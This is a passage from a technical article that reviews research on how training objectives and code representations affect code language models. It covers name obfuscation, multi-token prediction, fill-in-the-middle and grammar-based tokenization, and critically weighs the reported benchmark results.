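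The models picked up relations of meaning early and lost them later, which seems to reverse the usual order. But they may still have learned the simpler regularity first, because a colour depends on one input token and the full answer on two. The result therefore counts against treating "simple" and "syntactic" as the same thing. It doesn't suggest that a code model would learn early what a loop computes, because Zhao and colleagues use "semantics" only for similarity between inputs, and they trained on one prediction per example instead of on every token.

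### Small savings late in training

The arithmetic on `count_above` compares the total reductions in loss from learning brackets and from learning operators, but the balance between them changes during training. Once a model has learned the brackets, they offer almost no further reduction in loss, and the training signal from each one shrinks. A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to its score is $-(1-p)$, so the training signal at that token is proportional to $1-p$.

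| Stage | 13 syntax tokens together | The operator `>` |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax tokens at 0.1, operator at 0.5 | 13 × 0.9 = 11.7 | 0.5 |
| Syntax tokens at 0.99, operator at 0.5 | 13 × 0.01 = 0.13 | 0.5 |

At first the 13 syntax tokens together outweigh the operator by more than 20 to 1, but once the model has learned them, the operator has nearly four times their combined weight. So the model can still learn a distinction that reduces the loss only slightly, though it may take longer. However, it can learn which operator to predict only if something earlier in the text distinguishes programs with `>` from programs with `>=`. Otherwise the signals from the two kinds of program cancel out, and the model keeps giving each operator a probability of one half.

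Measurements on a large scale support the idea that models learn different tokens at different times. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics, books, papers and code. They followed its loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training and levelled off again. They described the loss on token $i$ at training step $a$ by

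$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(a - \tau_i))]$$

where $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the final level, $\Delta_i$ the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ its sharpness, $\tau_i$ the time at its centre, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A token lowers the average loss only around its own $\tau_i$. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later on, so late in training, the remaining progress came from the tokens it had not yet learned.

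Wang and colleagues then gave more weight to texts whose tokens the model was due to learn in a chosen period of training, which made the loss fall 11% faster. The timing of learning can therefore be changed, which is encouraging for training tasks designed to correct the imbalance. But a token that a model learns late could just as easily be an unusual name or an obscure fact as the result of running a program. The model also never learned some of the tokens in their data.

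Even a very small reduction in loss can be enough for a model to learn to trace variables, as Wu and colleagues showed. But results are written out less often in ordinary code than in their programs, and informative names are everywhere, so following a program's execution is likely to reduce the loss even less. That reduction also competes with those from learning many rare names, facts and phrases.

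## Changing the training task to weaken surface cues

If names and common sequences let a model lower its loss without following the program, developers can change what the model has to predict so that those cues help less. They can keep the ordinary transformer and program text, and they don't have to run the programs. Names are the obvious cue to weaken first. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5 7B had to simulate a Java program and give its output. The program contained a method called `binomialCoefficient`, and the model used the mathematical formula instead of stepping through the loops.

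### Recovering hidden names

*DOBF* (Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues, 2021) points out that when masked-token training hides tokens at random, most of the hidden tokens in code are brackets, commas and keywords, which a model soon learns to predict perfectly. Hidden names are often easy too, because the model can copy them from elsewhere in the code. If one `n` in `count_above` is hidden, two others are still visible.

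They therefore replaced every occurrence of a name with the same placeholder and trained the model to list the original names. With all its names replaced, `count_above` looks like this:

```python
def FUNC_0(VAR_0, VAR_1):
    VAR_2 = 0
    for VAR_3 in VAR_0:
        if VAR_3 > VAR_1:
            VAR_2 += 1
    return VAR_2
```

The model now has to infer the names from what the code does. In an example from Roziere and colleagues, their model names a list `queue` if the program removes elements with `.pop(0)`, which takes the oldest element, and `stack` if it uses `.pop()`, which takes the newest. The two programs differ by one character, and predicting the name well depends on that character. Similarly, the `>` in `count_above` should make the original name more likely than `count_at_least`. The operator now affects the loss on the name, but only to the extent that programmers choose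 names that precisely.

DOBF recovered 45.6% of the names exactly when all of them were hidden, and 49.7% if it had first been trained on masked tokens. With that earlier training, it outperformed masked-token training alone on code search and on translating Java to Python, where 40.0% of its translations passed their tests, compared with 35.6%. It did slightly worse on translating Python to Java, with 44.1% against 45.4%. A model trained only to recover names did worse on code search than one trained only on masked tokens. Name recovery therefore seems to work better as an addition to masked-token training than as a replacement for it.

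### ObscuraCoder

Paul and colleagues applied the idea to models trained by next-token prediction. They built ObscuraX, a collection of about 55 million pairs of source code and its obfuscated version, in C, C++, Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript. Their tool replaces a varying share of the names, up to 90%, so the model always has some clues left. In about a quarter of the pairs, it also replaces the names of imported libraries. This breaks the program, but the model then has to identify each library from how the code uses it.

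Each pair becomes one training text, with a marker between the two versions that gives the direction of translation. Half the pairs go from the original to the obfuscated version and half go the other way. The loss for the new ObscuraCoder models covers every token of both versions, while DOBF's loss covers only the list of names.

Restoring the original probably teaches the model to choose names that fit the code, as in DOBF, while obfuscating it probably teaches the model to track which occurrences refer to the same variable, since each variable needs a single placeholder. Neither direction makes the choice between `>` and `>=` harder, because the model can copy the operator from the first version. The operator matters more than before only because it affects which names are likely.

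To measure the effect, Paul and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and ObscuraCoder models in four sizes, with 255 million, 491 million, 1.2 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Both kinds had the same architecture and read about 272 billion tokens, starting with the same 90 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text. The complete mixtures, in billions of tokens, were:

| Training material | Ordinary models | ObscuraCoder |
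|---|---|---|
| Text, documentation and tutorials | 120 | 120 |
| Source code | 152 | 64 |
| Obfuscated code alone | 0 | 30 |
| Translation pairs | 0 | 58 |

ObscuraCoder did better on every test and at every size. The next table shows the results for the models with 2.8 billion parameters, including two more that Paul and colleagues trained for comparison. One used a version of the DOBF task instead of translation. The other was the finished ordinary model, trained for another 8 billion tokens on translation pairs.

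| Test | Ordinary | ObscuraCoder | DOBF task | Pairs added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, one attempt | 10.79% | 14.77% | 13.18% | 10.68% |
| BigCodeBench, 25 attempts | 31.95% | 48.78% | 43.65% | 33.74% |
| Multipl-E, one attempt | 16.70% | 23.55% | 20.32% | 17.92% |
| ReCode, format edits | 34.70% | 45.29% | 37.92% | 35.65% |
| ReCode, syntax edits | 26.20% | 35.97% | 29.10% | 26.86% |
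| ReCode, function edits | 14.72% | 20.11% | 16.69% | 15.85% |

BigCodeBench contains programming problems that require library calls, and Multipl-E tests code completion in several languages, here C++, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript. The scores are pass rates, and with 25 attempts a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes. ReCode, the test most relevant to surface cues, makes meaning-preserving changes to the prompts of HumanEval's short problems and checks whether the model's completions still pass.

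ObscuraCoder's large gains on ReCode don't show that it relies less on surface patterns, because a model that is better at programming in general would also solve more of the altered problems. In relative terms, its pass rate was 37% higher than the ordinary model's on problems with syntax edits and 41% higher on Multipl-E, whose problems were unaltered. The comparison is rough because Multipl-E covers several languages, but if the training had mainly made the model less sensitive to the form of the code, the gain should have been larger on the altered problems.

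On defect detection, where a fine-tuned model classifies code as defective or not, the ordinary model was right 64.73% of the time and ObscuraCoder 65.58%. Seven other code models of up to 3 billion parameters, trained on between 1 and 5.6 trillion tokens, all scored between 61.9% and 66.4%, so this test hardly distinguishes between models.

The ordinary models' 152 billion tokens of code were two copies of the same 76 billion, which also complicates the comparison. ObscuraCoder trained on some code more than once too, but often in altered form, and varied versions may teach a model more than exact repeats, regardless of how the names change. The handicap may be small, because Paul and colleagues limited each piece of code to three appearances, a level of repetition that earlier research had found acceptable. The study has no control that renames variables to other *informative* names, so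 it can't show how much of the gain comes from variety.

The DOBF comparison is some evidence that the details of the task matter. The DOBF model's training data also contained obfuscated code, and the model beat the ordinary one on all six rows of the table, but it achieved only about 30% of ObscuraCoder's gain on syntax edits and 60% of the gain on BigCodeBench with one attempt. Paul and colleagues point out that it also learned from fewer tokens, because its loss covered only the names, not the obfuscated code.

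Adding translation pairs to a finished model achieved little, and Paul and colleagues conclude that the training has to come early. But the finished model got only 8 billion tokens of pairs, whereas ObscuraCoder got 88 billion tokens of pairs and obfuscated code, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity.

It is also unknown whether the method would help larger models. Paul and colleagues expect it would, since ObscuraCoder's lead in percentage points mostly grew with size. The trend is less clear in relative terms, since the lead on Multipl-E was 38% for the smallest model, about 50% for the two middle sizes and 41% for the largest. More data can also outweigh the change of task. StarCoder2 3B, trained on about twelve times as much text, scored 47.66% on ReCode's syntax edits. Other researchers cannot easily test the models further. *More Context, Mixed Results*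 (2026), a study of recovering names in obfuscated code, could not obtain public copies of either ObscuraCoder or its DOBF counterpart. The study also notes that the placeholders mark which names are missing. A model could learn to handle marked gaps well and still be misled by ordinary names that are wrong.

### Choosing the equivalent program

*Is Next Token Prediction Sufficient for GPT?* (2024) tests the dependence on names more directly. The researchers suspected that code models treat a program as an unordered collection of keywords. They gave a model one program and two candidates, only one of which was equivalent to it, and checked which candidate's representation was more similar to the original program's. They represented each program by averaging the last layer's activations over all its tokens.

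An equivalent candidate was either another solution to the same problem or the original with its names replaced by placeholders. A wrong candidate was either a solution to a different problem or the original with some consecutive lines shuffled. The test used about 16,000 sets of Java programs, and guessing would score 50%.

Code Llama 7B chose the renamed program over an unrelated one only 1.54% of the time, and the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder did so 3.08% of the time. Code Llama also usually placed the shuffled copy closer to the original than it placed a correct alternative solution.

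These scores show that the averaged activations depend heavily on names, but not that the model can't recognise equivalent programs, because next-token training doesn't require equivalent programs to have similar averages. To address this objection, the researchers also tested the models with a written prompt, and Code Llama and StarCoder still struggled. But the researchers asked which candidate was "most relevant" to the original. A copy with two lines out of place is arguably quite relevant, so the models may have been judging relevance rather than equivalence.

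The researchers' remedy, Next Token Prediction+, further trains an already trained model on three tasks at once. On ordinary functions, the model predicts the next token. On renamed functions, it predicts the tokens of the original, so after a beginning with placeholder names it should expect the real ones. On shuffled functions, it predicts the next token in the undamaged parts and a special "void" token in the damaged part, so that it doesn't learn to write code in the wrong order. The training loss is the sum of the three tasks' losses. The researchers first used dependency analysis to discard shuffles that don't change a function's behavior, such as swapping two independent assignments.

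They also tried each task on its own. The results for Code Llama 7B were:

| Correct choice against wrong choice | Before | All three tasks | Ordinary code only | Renamed code only | Shuffled code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other solution, unrelated program | 66.91% | 79.6% | 75.8% | 68.66% | 68.32% |
| Renamed copy, unrelated program | 1.54% | 35.13% | 3.66% | 42.2% | 1.83% |
| Other solution, shuffled copy | 36.82% | 59.40% | 47.15% | 32.13% | 72.27% |

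Training on renamed code improved the model's performance on renamed code but slightly harmed it on shuffled code. Training on shuffled code helped with shuffled code but had no effect on renamed code. If either task had taught the model to follow a program's logic, it should have helped with both. The model seems to have learned to recognise the two kinds of edit that the researchers tested. Most of the improvement in the first row came from training on more ordinary code.

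A stricter test would use a kind of edit that the training did not include. For future work, the researchers suggest replacing logical symbols, which would include changing `>` to `>=`.

Next Token Prediction+ also improved code completion slightly. On a Python benchmark, the share of tokens predicted correctly rose from 83.57% to 86.51% for Code Llama 7B and from 86.9% to 87.23% for StarCoder. These scores measure agreement with the original text, and the researchers did not run the completed programs. They also didn't report completion scores for a model given only the additional standard training, which might have improved as much.

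### Predicting several tokens ahead

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, left the code as it was and trained models to predict the next $n$ tokens at every position. The loss becomes

$$L_n(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(w_{t+i} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t)$$

and $n=1$ gives ordinary next-token prediction. The model has one shared body and $n$ small output sections called heads, one for each distance. Once training is over, developers can discard all the heads except the first and use the model normally.

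They suggest that this works by giving more weight to decisions that shape the text that follows. Suppose a text runs `1 2 3 4 5 A B C` and only the step from `5` to `A` is hard to predict. Ordinary training incurs a high loss once, when the model predicts `A` after `5`. When the model predicts the next $n=3$ tokens, it also has to predict `A` after `3` and after `4`, `B` after `4` and after `5`, and `C` after `5`. All of these predictions depend on the hard step, so the loss now has six difficult terms instead of one. In general, the hard step gets a weight of $n(n+1)/2$, and a step that doesn't affect later tokens gets $n$. For $n=4$, the weights are 10 and 4.

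The same idea can be written in terms of information. If $X$ is the next token and $Y$ the one after it, the uncertainty that two-token prediction targets is

$$H(X) + H(Y) = 2I(X;Y) + H(X \mid Y) + H(Y \mid X)$$

where $I(X;Y)$ is the information that the two tokens share. Ordinary prediction of $X$ counts this shared part once. The last term comes up again at the next position anyway, so the main change is that the shared part counts twice.

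The argument explains why the method might help a model plan its code, but it has little bearing on program meaning. In `count_above`, the `if` that begins the loop's body has many consequences for the text, because a condition and an indented statement must follow, while the choice between `>` and `>=` has almost none. The next tokens are `t`, a colon and `n += 1` in either case, so the operator gets no extra weight. The choice matters only when the program runs or when a line states a result, and such a line is usually much more than four tokens away.

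Gloeckle and colleagues tested the method on models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on at least 91 billion tokens of code. They kept the total number of parameters equal, so models with extra heads had smaller bodies. The method made small models worse but improved large ones. At 13 billion parameters, a model trained this way solved 12% more HumanEval problems than a standard model, and 17% more problems on MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks.

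For 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens, predicting four tokens at once raised the first-attempt pass rate from 30.0% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 22.8% to 24.0% on HumanEval. Predicting eight lowered the HumanEval score to 20.0%. With a trillion training tokens, from about four passes through the data, the gain from predicting four tokens shrank to 2.4 points on MBPP, and the first-attempt score on HumanEval didn't improve. Part of the benefit may therefore come from faster learning rather than better final performance.

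The effect was much larger in models that read code one byte at a time, where training to predict eight bytes ahead raised the MBPP pass rate from 19.3% to 32.3%. Most bytes only continue a word that has already begun, so a next-byte model can make most of its predictions well from local patterns. The gain supports the claim that the loss favours such patterns, but ordinary tokens already cover several bytes, so there is less to correct in models that use them.

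A small experiment on arithmetic comes closer to testing program meaning. Models with up to 100 million parameters had to compute the result of a series of operations on polynomials. Multi-token prediction improved their accuracy, including on expressions with more operations than any in training, though accuracy there stayed low. It helped more than increasing model size from 30 million to 100 million parameters. In this task, as in the variable-tracing experiment by Wu and colleagues, every text ends with the correct result, which is rare in ordinary code.

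*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with multi-token prediction, so many current models have not had pure next-token training. The method's popularity is weak evidence about what it teaches, though, because developers also adopted it for speed. The extra heads can draft several tokens at once for the model to check, which lets the model generate text faster.

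In Teoh's own experiments, a 1.2-billion-parameter model given multi-token training on web text was slightly worse at predicting the next token than one trained the ordinary way, with a perplexity of 10.89 compared with 10.57. But after Teoh fine-tuned both models on Python using only next-token prediction, the multi-token model solved more HumanEval problems within 64 attempts, 40.85% compared with 39.02%. So a model can have a higher next-token loss and still be better prepared to learn to program.

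Teoh found that about 80% of the training signal that reaches the model's body from the extra heads is a noisy component that works against next-token learning. Removing this component, which in effect trains the extra heads to match the model's own later predictions, raised the HumanEval score to 43.90% and lowered perplexity to 10.74. Neither Teoh nor Gloeckle and colleagues tested whether the method makes models less sensitive to renaming, so the gains could come from better planning of the text instead.

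### Filling in the middle

Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to predict missing code from the code before and after it. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) cut documents into three pieces at random points and moved the middle piece to the end, with markers to show which piece is which. The model then does ordinary next-token prediction on the rearranged text, so it has the text from both sides of the gap when it predicts the middle. They rearranged half of the training documents for their main models.

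If the gap in `count_above` is the line `n = 0`, the model has already read `n += 1` and `return n`, so it can infer that something has to set `n` first. The task thus rewards attention to how a program uses its variables later on. It could sometimes also reward attention to what the program computes. If the gap covers the comparison operator and the line `assert count_above([3, 5, 5], 5) == 0` follows the function, the model reads the expected result before it has to choose between `>` and `>=`, and only `>` gives 0. In normal order, the model has to choose the operator before it reads the assertion. However, files with such an assertion are probably uncommon, and a random gap will seldom fall on the operator.

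Bavarian and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with and without the rearranged documents. The models trained with them were better at filling gaps and had the same ordinary next-token loss as the models trained without them. But they also had the same pass rates on HumanEval, where a model writes a function from beginning to end. If filling gaps had taught the models much about what programs do, they should have written more correct programs.

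Bavarian and colleagues also found that changes to training often had a negligible effect on the gap-filling loss but a large effect on the share of gaps that models filled correctly. In one comparison, the loss fell by only 0.001 nats per token, while pass rates rose consistently across model sizes. So although only a small share of the loss depends on a program's meaning, reducing that share may still bring a large gain in ability.

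They also tried to teach gap-filling to a finished model. Of 16 attempts with different settings, only one matched a model that had learned the skill during its original training on 100 billion tokens. That attempt used another 50 billion tokens, with 90% of the documents rearranged and a learning rate as high as in pre-training. By comparison, Paul and colleagues added 8 billion tokens of translation pairs to their finished models, which seems too little to establish that late obfuscation training fails.

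Programmers often insert code into the middle of a file, so gap-filling is useful in a coding assistant whether or not it teaches the model what programs mean. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* gives Code Llama as an example of models trained to fill gaps. Yet Code Llama 7B's representations placed an unrelated program closer to the original than they placed a renamed copy more than 98% of the time, so gap-filling had not stopped them from depending on names.

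### Equivalent programs and compiler code

Contrastive training works directly on a model's representations. The model receives a program, an equivalent version of it and some other programs, and the loss is low when the model represents the first two as similar to each other and different from the rest. Jain and colleagues trained ContraCode this way on JavaScript in 2020, using a tool to generate the equivalent versions by making changes that preserved each program's meaning. Roziere and colleagues say it outperformed earlier pre-training methods on downstream tasks.

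What such a model learns depends on which other programs it has to tell apart from the original. It can distinguish `count_above` from a function that opens a file without working out what either one does. To learn that `>` and `>=` differ, it would need the `>=` version among those other programs. Paul and colleagues argue that a shortage of varied equivalent programs has also held back both contrastive training and translation between equivalent programs, and they present random renaming as an easier way to produce variety on a large scale. But renaming changes only the names in a program, so the resulting pair is much easier to match than two programs that solve the same problem with different algorithms.

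NatGen, from 2022, is an example of the translation approach. It was trained to restore original code from equivalent but unnatural rewrites. The model has to change the text while keeping the behaviour the same. It also has to learn which form programmers prefer, such as `i = i + 1` over `i = 1 + i`, so the task rewards knowledge of surface habits as well as equivalence.

Other researchers have used intermediate representations, the code that compilers produce on the way from source code to machine instructions. Paul and colleagues cite two studies that paired this code with source code to improve models' performance across programming languages, one by Szafraniec and colleagues (2023) and their own earlier IRCoder (2024). Intermediate code spells out steps that source code leaves implicit. A loop, for example, becomes a test and a jump back to its start, so control flow appears in the text.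 Different languages can also share one intermediate form, which gives the model a common reference for constructs that look different in C++ and Rust. But a compiler translates a program without running it on an input, so the intermediate code for `count_above` would show different comparison instructions for `>` and `>=`, but not that the function returns 0 with the first and 2 with the second.

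## The view that program structure should be built into the model

Hiding names, predicting several tokens ahead and filling in gaps all change what a model must predict, but the program still reaches the model as a flat sequence of tokens. Some researchers think this form is part of the problem. A parser can build the exact syntax tree of `count_above` almost instantly, but a language model has to infer it from line breaks and indentation. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grammar-Based Code Representation* that treating code like natural language makes it harder for a model to recognise a program's structure. If developers supplied the structure directly, the model could perhaps use more of its training to learn what programs do.

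Building program structure into a model doesn't teach it what programs mean. Replacing `>` with `>=` can change what a program does, but the syntax tree keeps the same shape. Probes also suggest that models without built-in structure already encode much of the syntax tree. The case for building structure in therefore depends on whether it helps models write more correct programs.

### Data flow and syntax trees in older models

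GraphCodeBERT receives a program's data flow as part of its input. After the comment and the code, the input lists the program's variables, with one entry, or node, for each place where a variable appears. `count_above` would have nine. The graph then controls which positions in the input can exchange information. When position $i$ gathers information from position $j$, the weight it gives to $j$ is proportional to

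$$\exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

where $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how relevant $j$ is to $i$, and $d$ is a constant. $M_{ij}$ is 0 if the exchange is allowed and $-\infty$ if not, which makes the weight zero. Among the program's variables and tokens, a node can draw only on itself, its own token in the code and the nodes its value comes from. The node for the returned `n` can thus draw on the `n` in `n += 1` but not on `t`.

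GraphCodeBERT had two pre-training tasks besides filling in hidden tokens. It had to predict the data-flow links of a random 20% of the nodes and, for another 20%, which token in the code each node came from. Guo and colleagues tested it on code search using mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right program comes first in the results, one half if it comes second, and so on. CodeBERT averaged 0.693 and GraphCodeBERT 0.713. Dropping either new task lowered the score to between 0.703 and 0.707.

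The gain is small, and data flow may not account for all of it. The version "without data flow" has exactly the same scores as CodeBERT in all six programming languages, so it appears to be CodeBERT itself. GraphCodeBERT started from CodeBERT's parameters and trained for another 200,000 batches on the same dataset, which might have improved it even without data flow.

Guo and colleagues also give an example of what data flow adds. A function computes both a sum and a mean, and its comment describes a sum. When they changed the function to return the mean, GraphCodeBERT correctly classified the comment as no longer matching, but the version without data flow still scored the match at 0.86 out of 1. The edit changes where the returned value comes from, so it changes the data-flow graph, unlike a change from `>` to `>=`.

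Gong, Elhoushi and Cheung (2024) used the syntax tree only during training in *AST-T5*, so that the finished model could read ordinary text. Their 277-million-parameter model is based on T5, which learns by filling in hidden stretches of text. First, they split long files into chunks of 1,024 tokens, using an algorithm to choose the splits that cut through the fewest branches of the tree. Second, they hid complete branches instead of random stretches. In `count_above`, the hidden part might be `x > t`, the line `n += 1` or the entire loop, whereas ordinary T5 training might hide `t:` and the `n` on the next line.

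They added the changes one at a time and then raised the share of hidden tokens from 15% to 25%.

| Training | HumanEval pass rate | Exact bug fixes, short methods | Defect detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary T5 | 5.2% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Splitting files along the tree | 7.2% | 22.5% | 65.9% |
| Also hiding complete branches | 9.6% | 23.3% | 66.0% |
| Also hiding 25% of tokens | 14.0% | 23.8% | 65.8% |

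The two structural changes together raised the HumanEval score by 4.4 points, and hiding more tokens raised it by another 4.4. Gong and colleagues did not train ordinary T5 with 25% of its tokens hidden, so it's unclear how much of the second gain depended on the syntax tree. The hidden branches could be up to 100 tokens long, compared with an average of three tokens in ordinary T5 training. Filling in a long passage is closer to writing a function, so hiding long random stretches might have helped too.

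### Programs as sequences of grammar rules

Both of these models come from the masked-token tradition. GrammarCoder, by Liang and colleagues, uses ordinary next-token prediction but changes the tokens. A parser turns each program into the list of grammar rules that build its syntax tree, working from the top of the tree down and from left to right. The model's vocabulary contains its usual tokens plus a new token for each rule. The rules cover the structure of the program, and the usual tokens fill in names and values. In a simplified version of this scheme, `count_above` looks like this, with the names and numbers on the right:

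```
function → name parameters block     count_above
parameters → name name               xs, t
block → assignment for return
assignment → name = number           n, 0
for → name in name block             x, xs
block → if
if → comparison block
comparison → name > name             x, t
block → increment
increment → name += number           n, 1
return → name                        n
```

If a programmer indents `return n` by four spaces too many, the function stops after the first element. In plain text, only the spaces before `return` change, and these are often a single token. In the grammar version, the third line becomes `block → assignment for` and the sixth becomes `block → if return`. The mistake now changes two rules, and the model produces the first of them before it writes any of the loop. But typing `>=` instead of `>` changes only the comparison rule, so that mistake is no more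 visible than it was in the text.

Liang and colleagues started from two existing models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. They trained one copy of each on about 10.5 billion more tokens of Python code and textbooks in plain form, and another copy on the same data in grammar form. The pass rates were:

| Starting model and test | Before | More plain training | Grammar training |
|---|---|---|---|
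| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP | 56.7% | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval | 34.8% | 43.9% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5, MBPP | 60.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5, HumanEval | 37.2% | 50.6% | 63.4% |

On MBPP, the grammar version of DeepSeek-Coder scored almost seven points higher than the plain version trained on the same data, and on HumanEval it scored nearly 20 points higher. Fewer syntax errors can't explain these gains, because fewer than three of the plain models' programs failed to parse on each benchmark.

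Liang and colleagues argue that plain models act like "careless programmers" who overlook small but important details, and that representing code as grammar rules makes those details harder to miss. In one example, the plain DeepSeek-Coder's answer needed only a pair of parentheses to be correct. Adding them changes the text by two characters, but it also changes how the operations are nested, so several grammar rules change.

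They tested this on CodeNanoFix, a collection of incorrect programs paired with corrections by the same programmers. On average, turning the incorrect version into the correct one took 14.33 insertions, deletions and replacements in plain tokens, and 27.43 in grammar form. Some of this increase may only reflect longer sequences, if the full grammar needs more symbols for the same code. They also trained classifiers to judge whether programs were correct. GrammarCoder 1.3B had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 79.3 out of 100, compared with 67.1 for the original DeepSeek-Coder. But GrammarCoder had been trained on an additional 10.5 billion tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grammar. The pass rates are much better evidence that the method works than these tests are of why it works. If the explanation is right, most of the gain should come from avoiding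 errors such as misplaced parentheses and returns, with little improvement on errors such as `>=` for `>`.

In *GramTrans*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation, that models do better with forms of code that are easier to parse. Even syntax trees and grammar rules reach the model as a string of symbols that it has to parse. The researchers measure ease by the type of parser that a form needs. The easiest forms, called LL(1), let a parser choose the right rule by looking at only the next symbol. Ordinary Python expressions aren't LL(1), because a parser that sees `x` next can't tell whether it starts a comparison, starts a call or stands alone. Writing `x > t` as `> x t` puts the operator first, so the parser can identify the comparison immediately.

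To test this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on maths word problems with answers written as short Python programs, using four forms of the same programs. The pass rates followed the predicted order, from 82.0% for the easiest form to 80.4% for the hardest. They found these differences statistically significant, but they compared the five best checkpoints of each model, which doesn't show how much the scores would vary if each model were trained again. The programs also contained no loops or conditions. Zhang and colleagues then built a tool that converts any language with a context-free grammar into an LL(1) form. They report that this form beat both plain text and grammar rules on Python and Java, with three starting models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

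### Syntax-aware tokens and grammar constraints

Other work suggests that new tokens can make a model lose some of what it has already learned. Berko, Alieksieiev and Holovko, in *Syntax-aware tokenizer for Go code style analysis*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to detect eight kinds of style violation in Go programs. One version used ordinary tokens, and the other used tokens from the syntax tree, such as one for an identifier or one for an `if`. They varied how many of the model's layers could change during fine-tuning. The table shows the F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

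| What fine-tuning could change | Ordinary tokens | Syntax-aware tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on top of the model | 0.066 | 0.290 |
| Also the last layer | 0.470 | 0.340 |
| Also the last four layers | 0.718 | 0.313 |

The early lead in the first row is partly an artefact, because the syntax-aware model could also adjust its embeddings, the numbers that represent each token. This gave it 262 million adjustable parameters, against 16,400 for the ordinary model. When both could adjust their embeddings, the gap in a separate validation test was only 0.282 to 0.215. Berko and colleagues think the ordinary model overtook the syntax-aware one because it could build on what Llama had learned about ordinary tokens during pre-training.

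The design of the new tokens may also have hurt the syntax-aware model's performance. One of the style rules concerns capitalised names of local variables, and a generic token for identifiers would hide the capital letters. A generic token for binary operators would hide the difference between `>` and `>=`. The researchers also had only about 1,500 training programs, whereas GrammarCoder learned its new vocabulary from billions of tokens. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against adding new tokens to a finished model with little training data than against grammar-based training in general.

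Developers can also enforce grammar without any training, by constraining what a model writes. *SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) runs a parser on the unfinished program before each new token. The parser works out which kinds of symbol could come next, and SynCode sets to zero the probability of almost every token that doesn't fit. After `if x`, for example, it would allow `>` and `>=` but not `return`. To keep this fast, SynCode builds a table in advance of which tokens fit each situation in the grammar.

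On average, SynCode removed 96% of syntax errors from Python and Go programs. Nearly all the remaining invalid programs were unfinished when the model reached the length limit. Yet the share of HumanEval programs that passed their tests hardly changed.

| Model and language | Programs with syntax errors | With SynCode | Pass rate | With SynCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, Python | 291 | 2 | 11.2% | 11.5% |
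| WizardCoder 1B, Python | 36 | 3 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| WizardCoder 1B, Go | 1,031 | 50 | 9.3% | 9.5% |

Each model wrote 20 programs per problem, or about 3,300 in total. Nearly a third of WizardCoder's Go programs had syntax errors, but fixing almost all of these errors raised the pass rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Most of the programs with errors would evidently have failed even with correct syntax. Constraints helped more with SQL, a language for querying databases, where the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B rose from 28.6% to 34.9%.

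These models are small and old, but newer ones make fewer syntax errors, so they have even less to gain from enforced syntax in common languages. The result also fits with GrammarCoder's. Making programs valid adds little, so whatever GrammarCoder gained from grammar presumably came from better choices among valid programs.

### Why large models have kept plain tokens

Despite GrammarCoder's results, there are several practical obstacles to changing how all code models read programs. Code models also have to read documentation, tutorials and conversations that mix code and prose, and a Python parser can't parse such a text as a whole. Liang and colleagues discarded every program that didn't parse, and they acknowledge that the method may waste data of this kind.

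Programmers also want help with unfinished or broken code. They may need a completion after typing half a name or leaving a bracket open, and code that needs repair may not have a valid syntax tree. A plain-token model can continue the text without a tree, so Gong and colleagues used the tree only in training.

Building structure into the model can also enlarge its vocabulary. Python's rules added about 1,200 tokens to GrammarCoder's. The Stack, which Gong and colleagues used, covers 358 programming languages, and adding 1,200 tokens for each would require more than 400,000, nearly three times Qwen2.5's entire vocabulary. Developers could support only the most common languages, but they would still need to maintain a parser and a converter for each one. Structure can also lengthen sequences. Guo and colleagues found that adding the syntax tree to the input made code search worse for short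 programs, apparently because the tree was too deep and complicated. The full version of GramTrans lengthens programs, although a partial version scores almost as well at close to the original length.

Finally, scale can partly substitute for built-in structure. OpenCoder 1.5B, a plain-token model trained on more than 900 billion tokens, scored higher than GrammarCoder 1.3B on MBPP (70.6% to 68.3%) but lower on HumanEval (54.3% to 63.4%). After instruction tuning, OpenCoder was within a point of the best GrammarCoder model on both benchmarks. The models had different training data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a developer with enough data may not need grammar rules. Ugare and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models with altered architectures or tokenizers had not yet matched the best standard ones. Liang and colleagues tested no model with more than 1.5 billion parameters,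 so it is an open question whether their gains would hold in one a hundred times larger.

### Models that don't write from left to right

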